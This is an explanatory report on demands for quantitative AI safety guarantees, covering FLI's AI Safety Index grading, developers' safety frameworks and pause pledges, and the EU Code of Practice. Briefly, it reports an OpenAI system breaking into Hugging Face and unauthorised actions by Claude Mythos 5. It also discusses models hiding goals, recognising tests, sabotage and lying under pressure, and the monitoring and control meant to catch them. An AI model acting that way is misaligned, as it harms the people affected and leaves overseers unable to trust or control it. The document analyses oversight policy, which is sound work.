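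Advocates can defend that difference too. Even the worst reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, whereas losing control of a very advanced AI might be permanent and affect everyone. FLI says it is "sensible and consistent" to set higher standards for products that could do more harm. This is a better argument for tier 2 than the precedents, but it depends on how likely and severe the danger from AI is. A government that accepted it would hold AI companies to a stricter rule than the United States has applied to reactors, airliners or drugs.

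## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies on quantitative guarantees?

About twice a year, FLI publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on their safety practices. The evidence behind the grades includes whether each company has published a numerical bound on the risk of losing control of its AI. None of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition had published one. The grades don't reliably show whether a company has published such a bound, because the panel can give top marks without one.

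### How a grade is made

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and three Chinese companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). FLI's staff chose 37 indicators, each a set of facts about a company's conduct, and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Best grade, Summer 2026 |
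|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ |
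| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosures, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B+ |

The staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, three months before GPT-6 Astra came out. Most of it came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and the press. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. For each domain, they wrote an evidence sheet that explained what each indicator covers, why it matters and what they had found about each company. The sheets also summarise relevant Chinese rules, American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice, as context for the panel.

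Seven reviewers read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every reviewer graded every domain. They didn't grade individual indicators, and FLI set no weights, so each reviewer decided how much an indicator should count. FLI then turned the letters into numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them to get each company's score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

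FLI seems to round down when it turns a score back into a letter. Anthropic got a C+ with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, although a later page of the same report still lists its grade as a C+ rather than the C on the scorecard.

Because each domain counts for a sixth of the total, a company could do well overall with no plan for controlling advanced AI. A company with an F in existential safety and As in the other five domains would average 3.33, a B+. An A in existential safety would raise Anthropic's overall grade only from a C+ to a B.

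### The existential safety domain

The first of the domain's four indicators is the company's strategy. FLI says that companies should ideally have detailed research agendas that are "highly likely" to solve the problems of aligning and controlling superintelligence "very soon". They should also be able to show that they would detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping. FLI wants them to specify when they would halt development, how they would defend their systems against hostile states and terrorists, how they would stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power, and how they would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment. The list is very demanding, but the closest it comes to giving a number is "highly likely".

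The second indicator is whether the company monitors its own models when its staff use them. FLI found a public plan for this at OpenAI and narrower or conditional commitments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found no public plan at the other five, although Z.ai described some safeguards in its survey response.

The third indicator counts publications on technical safety since 2023. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4, while the other four companies had none. The fourth covers support for outside researchers, such as grants, mentoring and access to models. The evidence sheet counts openly published model weights as access, which is fair for research. But because nobody can recall published weights, publishing them could also reasonably count against a company in this domain.

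According to FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because they had done more safety research and given more support to outsiders. The reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy. So the difference between a D+ and an F in this domain mostly reflects research activity, which doesn't establish that a company can bound the risk from its next model.

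None of the 37 indicators covers formal verification, and FLI doesn't mention it among its examples of relevant safety research. This is surprising because FLI's own standard would require a formal proof in tier 3. A reviewer who knew that a company had verified the software confining its agents might give the company credit, but FLI's staff have no indicator under which to look for such work.

### The "Quantitative Safety Plan" column

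The demand for numbers appears most directly in the evidence sheet on strategy. The sheet describes each company's strategy documents at length and has a separate column headed "Quantitative Safety Plan", which FLI defines as "quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk". All nine entries in that column are the same: "No public-facing quantitative safety plan found."

The column dates back to at least July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), an evidence sheet for that summer's edition, has an entry under the same heading for each of the seven companies. According to every entry, the company has presented no strategy that includes its own "quantitative assessment of its likelihood of success".

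By 2026 FLI had made the definition stricter. A company could have met the 2025 requirement by writing that its plan had a 70 per cent chance of working, but under the 2026 wording it would have to justify the claim that the chance of failure is no more than 30 per cent. The newer wording is closer to tier 2, although neither the column nor tier 2 specifies an acceptable level of risk or the period it should cover.

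The words "public-facing" don't rule out that a company has done such a calculation and kept it private. FLI's survey was an opportunity to find out. In one question, FLI asked whether the company has a plan to keep the AGI it is building "controllable, safe and beneficial". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai all said they did, but the question didn't cover how likely the plan is to work.

A company can also use numbers without having a bound. FLI's staff note that xAI's risk policy contains quantitative thresholds for a few critical risks, yet xAI has the same entry in the column as every other company and got an F for existential safety. These facts are consistent because a numerical threshold can determine when a company adds safeguards, but it doesn't measure how likely those safeguards are to fail.

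Since every company has the same entry, the column can't have affected the ranking. At most, it lowered all nine grades. It would be more informative if it showed whether a company has published nothing, published an estimate, bounded a narrow risk such as the failure rate of a particular monitor, or had its bound checked by outsiders. A company could then show progress long before it could bound the risk of losing control.

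### What earns an A

FLI gives its reviewers a grading scale for each domain. For existential safety, an A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards", as well as research plans for alignment and for preventing loss of control. It doesn't require a quantitative guarantee. FLI doesn't define "quantitative safeguards", and a filter that blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests in tests is one, even though it gives no bound on the harm from the other 5 per cent. A strict reviewer might still take the phrase to mean a bound on the risk of failure, especially after reading the column.

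A company can earn a B without providing any numbers. It needs clear objectives and technical approaches that are "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". Read literally, this wording would allow a plan with a 60 per cent chance of averting catastrophe, which no regulator applying FLI's own standard could accept. The leniency has made no difference so far, because no company has come near a B.

The panel wants more numbers in companies' safety frameworks. It advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and similarly advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. A separate assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), supports this criticism. It scores every provider below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, because thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable"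 without measurable conditions. But FLI's grading scale for safety frameworks is less strict than the panel's advice, since an A requires clear thresholds but not numerical ones.

### Four editions of grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) covered six companies in the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). It added DeepSeek in the summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), Alibaba Cloud in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and Mistral in 2026. These are the grades for existential safety.

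| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D- | F | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | D | D- | D | D |
| Meta | F | F | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |
| *Indicators in the whole Index* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
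| *Reviewers on the panel* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

No company has scored above a D+ in this domain in any edition. The summary of the Summer 2026 report says that no company "exceeds C-", which is literally true but implies that at least one company got a C-, and the scorecard shows none that did. The wording may be left over from a draft or reflect inconsistent rounding.

Small movements in the table mean little. OpenAI went from an F to a D in five months, during which FLI also changed some of the indicators and enlarged the panel from six reviewers to eight. If five reviewers grade a domain and one gives a C where a predecessor would have given an F, the average rises by 0.4, enough to turn a D into a D+ with no change at the company. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a change of reviewer explains a particular change in grade. They can be more confident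 in the broad pattern, which has held through several changes of panel. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have stayed just above failing in all four editions and OpenAI in three, while every other company has got an F each time.

### What the panellists say about guarantees

Stuart Russell, one of the four people who have served on every panel, commented on the first edition that "none of the current activity provides any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He added that such guarantees didn't seem possible for "giant black boxes" trained on vast amounts of data, and would only get harder as the systems got bigger, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). If so, he said, the current direction of the technology may be "a dead end".

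The first half of this remark is consistent with the evidence in every edition since. The second half is more pessimistic than *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Russell co-wrote the same year. That paper accepts a black-box AI if a verifier can check its output. The two are compatible if Russell meant that companies currently release black boxes with no such verifier. But if nobody can bound the risk from today's kind of AI, the identical entries in FLI's column reflect the limits of the science as much as any company's neglect. A company could then improve its entry only by building a different kind of system.

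In the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Russell said companies should prove that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". American reactors have no such requirement, and the figure is 10,000 times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Russell could still defend a stricter limit for AI because the harm could be greater. But testing alone could never show that a company meets this limit, because the rule of three would require 300 million years of operation without a failure.

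The 2026 reviewers criticised the methods that companies rely on instead. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The same reviewer objected that it deals with most problems but not all, and that it focuses on the inside of the model and ignores the setting in which people use it. Reviewers were also sceptical about monitoring a model's written reasoning, since that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

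A monitor that recognises a dangerous action and blocks it before it takes effect has prevented it, so "detection is not prevention" is too strong as a general claim. The point about "most" problems is better, and it bears directly on quantitative guarantees. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive set a goal of tools that "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Even if a tool caught 95 per cent of dangerous models, a regulator could not bound the risk without knowing how often developers produce dangerous models and what the missed 5 per cent could do.

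### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that the main weakness of its evidence is that companies control most of it. Poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and FLI's staff have to assume official reports are truthful. They can't assess how well companies protect model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose this, even though a developer can't control a stolen model. FLI also accepts that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that its benchmarks and incident records probably understate current harm.

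Reliance on public documents is less of a problem for the quantitative column than for the grades. FLI's standard requires the developer to supply the evidence, so a bound that nobody outside the company has seen doesn't meet it. A company can also easily refute its entry by producing a document that contains a bound. The grades are more affected because a secretive company with excellent internal safeguards could get the same F as a company with none.

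The grades are harder to interpret because reviewers choose their own weights. A reviewer who thinks only the strategy matters might give OpenAI an F for existential safety, while one who values research might give it a C. The average would be a D, which neither reviewer thinks is the right grade. FLI recognises a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. Fixed weights would make the grades more consistent, but FLI would then have to decide how much an interpretability paper should count relative to a plan to halt development.

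FLI also campaigns for laws that bad grades would seem to justify. Its staff choose the indicators, gather and summarise the evidence, and pick the panel. One evidence entry includes the opinion that Anthropic has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", although the document is meant to inform impartial graders. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Opposing a ban isn't a failure to share information. If reviewers weighted all the indicators within each domain equally, the survey and statement indicators would together make up 3.3 per cent of the overall grade, and a company's entire existential safety strategy would make up 4.2 per cent.

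Max Tegmark said of the Summer 2025 results that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that legally binding standards were the only solution. The grades support the first claim better than the second. They are evidence that companies haven't volunteered a credible plan, but they can't show that a legal requirement would produce one, particularly if Russell is right about black boxes.

The panel's independence is open to question too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its panellists are researchers and advocates who share those concerns. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They may have no financial conflicts, but reviewers can also be committed to a policy. Sneha Revanur, another member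 of all four panels, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Russell's position is the most awkward here, because he helped write the proposal for quantitative guarantees and also grades companies that don't offer them. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, was on the 2024 panel. But Russell is one of seven reviewers in 2026, and others have different backgrounds. Robert Trager, who joined that year, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which accepts qualitative risk modelling as a fallback.

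The index may also be biased in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic has come first overall in all four editions, and one of its early investors, Jaan Tallinn, sits on FLI's board. But the board doesn't set the grades, and Anthropic received only a C+, so this probably matters less than the panel's shared outlook. A panel less worried about superintelligence might have graded existential safety more generously or given it less attention, but it would have found the same nine entries in the quantitative column.

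## How have frontier AI developers responded?

Companies have responded to FLI in statements to journalists and in its survey. In the published statements, they say little about guarantees, so their safety frameworks better show what they offer instead.

### Statements about the Index

OpenAI and Google replied to the winter 2025 edition in The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. OpenAI said outside specialists were helping it to "build strong safeguards into our systems, and rigorously test our models". Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework and promised to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". Neither company mentioned a bound on the risk of losing control, although Stuart Russell demands one in the same article.

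The newspaper also approached Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai, but printed no comment from any of them or from Meta. xAI replied to Reuters that week with what appeared to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies".

Mistral, which came last in 2026, is the only company in this coverage to dispute how FLI grades. It told Axios that the Index penalises open models, whose customers can build in "the specific safety controls their context requires". This is a reasonable complaint about some of the grades, but the same openness makes a quantitative guarantee harder to imagine, because Mistral can't bound the risk from a model that others are free to retrain.

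### Answers to the survey

Five companies returned FLI's 2026 survey, a smaller share than for the previous survey, which five of eight companies had answered. Axios reports that Tegmark was pleased that more than half had taken part and took it as a sign that "they care". The respondents also changed. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark names Meta as the only American company that hadn't responded. Meta answered the next edition, but xAI did not.

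The survey was unlikely to produce a quantitative bound on risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, 16 of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, and nine cover safety practices, frameworks and teams.

### What a safety case is

Several developers now offer some form of *safety case*, which breaks a claim about one system in one setting into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

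Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) outlines an argument that a model able to help a science graduate make a known biological weapon will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has two parts, because an attacker could use the model as a customer or steal its weights. The developer might offer evidence that its filters are hard to get round to address misuse by customers, and describe its controls on third-party software to address theft.

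Some steps in a safety case may depend on expert judgment, whereas a computer can check every step of a formal proof. For example, experts have to judge whether a month of failed attacks on a filter is good evidence that the next attack will fail too. The main claim can also be worded without a number, as in "significantly more likely". A quantitative guarantee would have to include the probability of an attack without the model and how much the model adds to it.

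A safety case can still include stronger evidence. A developer could support one branch of the argument with a proof that its permission-checking software is correct, and another with a measured failure rate. Aguirre's version of tier 3 requires a safety case concluding that risk is below an authorised level. The companies have adopted the structure of a safety case without including an authorised risk level.

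### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December.

Anthropic's policy sets four capability thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that risk is contained. For the research threshold, Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced", which is about as direct a written reply to FLI's demand as any developer has given.

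Anthropic thinks outsiders should eventually decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough. In effect, it recommends that the industry demonstrate safety without having to provide a numerical risk estimate or a proof.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, so the process is closer to the FDA's review of a drug than to FLI's tier 2. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve the decision.

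Anthropic (2026) says that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Those words leave a lot of room. One reader might take them to mean a 2 per cent chance of misalignment and a 60 per cent chance of stopping the harm:

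0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 per cent.

Another might read them as 0.1 per cent and 80 per cent:

0.001 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02 per cent.

The second reader's risk is a fortieth of the first's, and both have read the claims fairly.

Anthropic's judgement of "very unlikely" also depends on combining weaker claims. It has four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its tests of the finished ones. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify a stronger claim if they would fail for different reasons. A model that is good at hiding its goals might undermine several of them at once, and the limitations listed in Anthropic's report include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

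Publishing the reasoning has the advantage of letting outside reviewers disagree with it. METR reviewed a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. But in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February 2026 Risk Report's argument that the danger from automated research was very low.

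FLI's standard would let an unconvinced regulator keep a model off the market, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) lets an unconvinced reviewer publish its objections. The RSP requires external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has had information removed by Anthropic that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic may keep a review requested by the Trust private.

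### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a more precise definition than any FLI has given for "major harm".

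OpenAI's framework gives no matching probability. Before OpenAI releases a model it rates "high", its staff write one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. The panel for the Future of Life Institute's Index wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the group.

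OpenAI explained the thinking behind this approach in a March 2025 statement of its safety principles. Under the first principle, "embracing uncertainty", the company wrote that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It had once pictured AGI as a single moment when a powerful system appears, which would call for extreme caution in advance. It now expects a series of gradually more capable systems and plans to learn from each how to make the next one safe. On that view, a developer that requires a guarantee before release would lack some of the evidence it needs.

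Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now at version 3.1, is built on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. Version 3, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This covers a stage that the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) tiers leave unclear. FLI's reviewers still couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

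Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explains how the company hopes to support safety cases. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that shares their aims, using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't check alone. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, as they would with an employee who might be a spy. These controls are meant to work even if the training fails.

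Google DeepMind's plan assumes that AI improves without large, sudden jumps, so that methods tested on today's models will mostly work on the next ones. How well nested oversight works in the MIT games depends on the same condition. If the assumption fails, the developer's evidence comes from a much weaker system than the one it is about to release. A quantitative guarantee would have to include the probability of such a jump, and Google DeepMind has no accepted way to calculate it.

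### xAI's numbers

xAI has done something that looks much more like what FLI wants. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 states numerical conditions for deployment. One is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Another is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise give as their beliefs. FLI's staff nevertheless recorded no quantitative safety plan for xAI, and they were right.

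Suppose a model answers 4 per cent of restricted requests, which meets the first condition. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the request. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56.

With 100 attempts it is 98 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and xAI could ban a user who keeps trying, but the benchmark doesn't measure either.

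The harm also depends on how many people try and how much an answer helps them. Take 10 attackers who each make 20 attempts, and suppose that an answer gives an attacker a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The expected number of attacks is

10 × 0.56 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006.

With 1,000 attackers and a 1 in 100 chance, the expected harm is 5.6. The model has the same score in both cases, but the expected harm differs by a factor of 10,000. SaferAI's cyber models are meant to estimate these missing terms, though the estimates are uncertain.

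The MASK condition is even further from a bound on harm. A model that lied under pressure 49 per cent of the time would meet it. Even a much lower rate would give little assurance of safety, because a single lie to an engineer in a key position might do great damage, though most lies do little.

The Future of Life Institute's Index panel also objected that xAI has no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. But a regulator could test a model against xAI's numerical thresholds in an afternoon, which it couldn't do with a standard such as "sufficiently minimize".

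### How the promise to pause became conditional

In the first frameworks, developers promised to stop if safety fell behind, a cruder assurance than the guarantees the campaign seeks. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original pledge, and the other early pledges are worded similarly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped such pledges.

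| Company | Earlier commitment | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outpace its safety procedures | 2026: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of its own recommendations to the industry |
| OpenAI | 2023: only models rated "high" or below after safeguards "can be developed further" | 2025: still halts at "critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
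| Google DeepMind | 2024: would hold back development or deployment, or add other protocols, if safeguards weren't ready | 2025: adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been the clearest. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the safeguards that each level of capability would need to keep risk acceptable. Semafor reports that an executive defended the change by questioning whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to being bound in advance.

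An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains two commitments to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong safety argument. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse.

If Anthropic built such a model while a careless rival was a month behind, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be safe. A binding promise would matter most in this case, but Anthropic thinks that keeping one here could do harm. The company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

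Both companies then paused training, apparently without any framework forcing them to. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had to stop its model training after one of its systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

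In November Anthropic went further by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

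Six weeks is a long delay when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, so these pauses are better evidence of good faith than the frameworks' wording. They still aren't guarantees, because Anthropic decided when to pause and will decide when it has done enough, and a regulator would have no standard to hold it to.

### The case against guarantees

Anthropic once tried something close to a quantitative safety margin. Its 2023 policy called for tests that would give warning while a model still needed six times its *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to reach a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the requirement a year later, saying its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions". It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

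Even defining what to measure has been difficult. One way for a model to cross the automated-research threshold is to help double the pace of AI progress. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by effective compute, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July revision excluded cases where AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

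The developers' best argument is that a company can't bound the risk of crossing the threshold if it can't state the threshold precisely. This is consistent with research on risk estimates in general, but it doesn't establish that release is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed judgements "more subjective than we would like". FLI would treat these problems as a reason to delay release.

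According to the argument from competition, if one careful company stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer study the most advanced models. A joint pause would need verification, and Anthropic's researchers point out that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). OpenAI said in a June 2026 report that governments should make the rules and that no "one lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

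This is a good argument against a unilateral promise, but a weak one against FLI's proposal for a law that binds every developer in the market. It is somewhat stronger internationally, because a national authority can refuse to let a foreign model on sale but can't stop a foreign company from building one. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He favours slowing down instead, along with a federal law on risk assessment and auditing.

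OpenAI's case for learning through deployment has some support from METR, whose reviewers wrote that they would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used it for weeks without a major incident. But such a record alone proves little about rare disasters. Four weeks without an incident show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the weekly chance of one is below about 53 per cent, so the rest of METR's confidence had to come from other evidence. Deployment is much better for discovering common failures that people can repair than for discovering irreparable ones.

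Researchers at the companies have also criticised provable safety directly. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, then at Anthropic, doubted that the guaranteed safe AI programme could guarantee safety, and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda sees no realistic route from interpretability to robust guarantees. Neither spoke for his employer. Their companies don't oppose proof in general, and Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists formal software verification and "provable inference" for language models among its recent research. The disagreement is about whether proofs can cover the AI's own behaviour.

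Some critics who want more caution also reject the developers' alternative. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic as believing that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

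### The odds that executives give

Executives have given probabilities in conversation that their companies don't defend in documents. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent in February 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked in 2011 about the odds of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

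In The Independent, Russell complains that AI company leaders admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". His complaint about justification is fair, since none of these three figures came with a calculation. Amodei would disagree that the numbers can't be improved. In the November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI means accepting "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and argues that careful training and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk very small.

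The executives' odds are compatible with the ratings in Anthropic's risk reports because the two cover different risks. The ratings describe the danger from Anthropic's own current models, while Amodei's 25 per cent covers everything that might go badly with AI, including other companies' systems and systems that nobody has built. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe as "very low". Ten months later Anthropic raised its rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The gap between "low" and 25 per cent is still one reason to ask for a calculation. Anthropic presumably expects to have to stop at some level of risk between the two, but it hasn't published that figure.

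## What did civil society ask of the EU Code of Practice, and what did it get?

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must estimate how likely their most advanced models are to cause serious harm, and how bad that harm would be. But they may give the estimate in words, and each company decides how much risk is acceptable. Campaigners for quantitative guarantees therefore got a required risk estimate but no numerical limit on risk.

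The code is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". This category starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, a hundredth of FLI's cap. The companies must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act gives few details, so the code's Safety and Security chapter supplies them. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

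### Who wrote it

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and several had already taken positions on numerical limits. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had argued with Koessler and Schuett that companies should base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which accepts qualitative risk modelling as a fallback.

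Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November and gave participants two weeks to comment. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) completed the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

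The European Commission says about 1,000 stakeholders took part. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, counts more than ten.

### What the campaigners wanted

FLI published its tiered standard, with risk limits set by public authorities, in February 2025, between the second and third drafts.

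SaferAI, the French nonprofit that models cyberattacks, has put more emphasis on getting companies to make estimates at all. In an August 2025 talk, its founder, Siméon Campos, gave the example of a company saying that, with certain safeguards and a certain limit on capability, there is a 1 to 10 per cent chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos thinks some companies probably make such estimates but don't publish them for fear of bad publicity.

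In June 2025, a month before the final text, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cited the draft code in its report on risk tiers. The Initiative suggested that tiers could reflect the *expected harm* from a system, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. It argued that deciding what level is unacceptable "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". But a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected harm as ten certain deaths, so both could fall into the same tier, a drawback for anyone worried mainly about catastrophe. FLI's bound would treat them differently because it is on the probability of a major harm.

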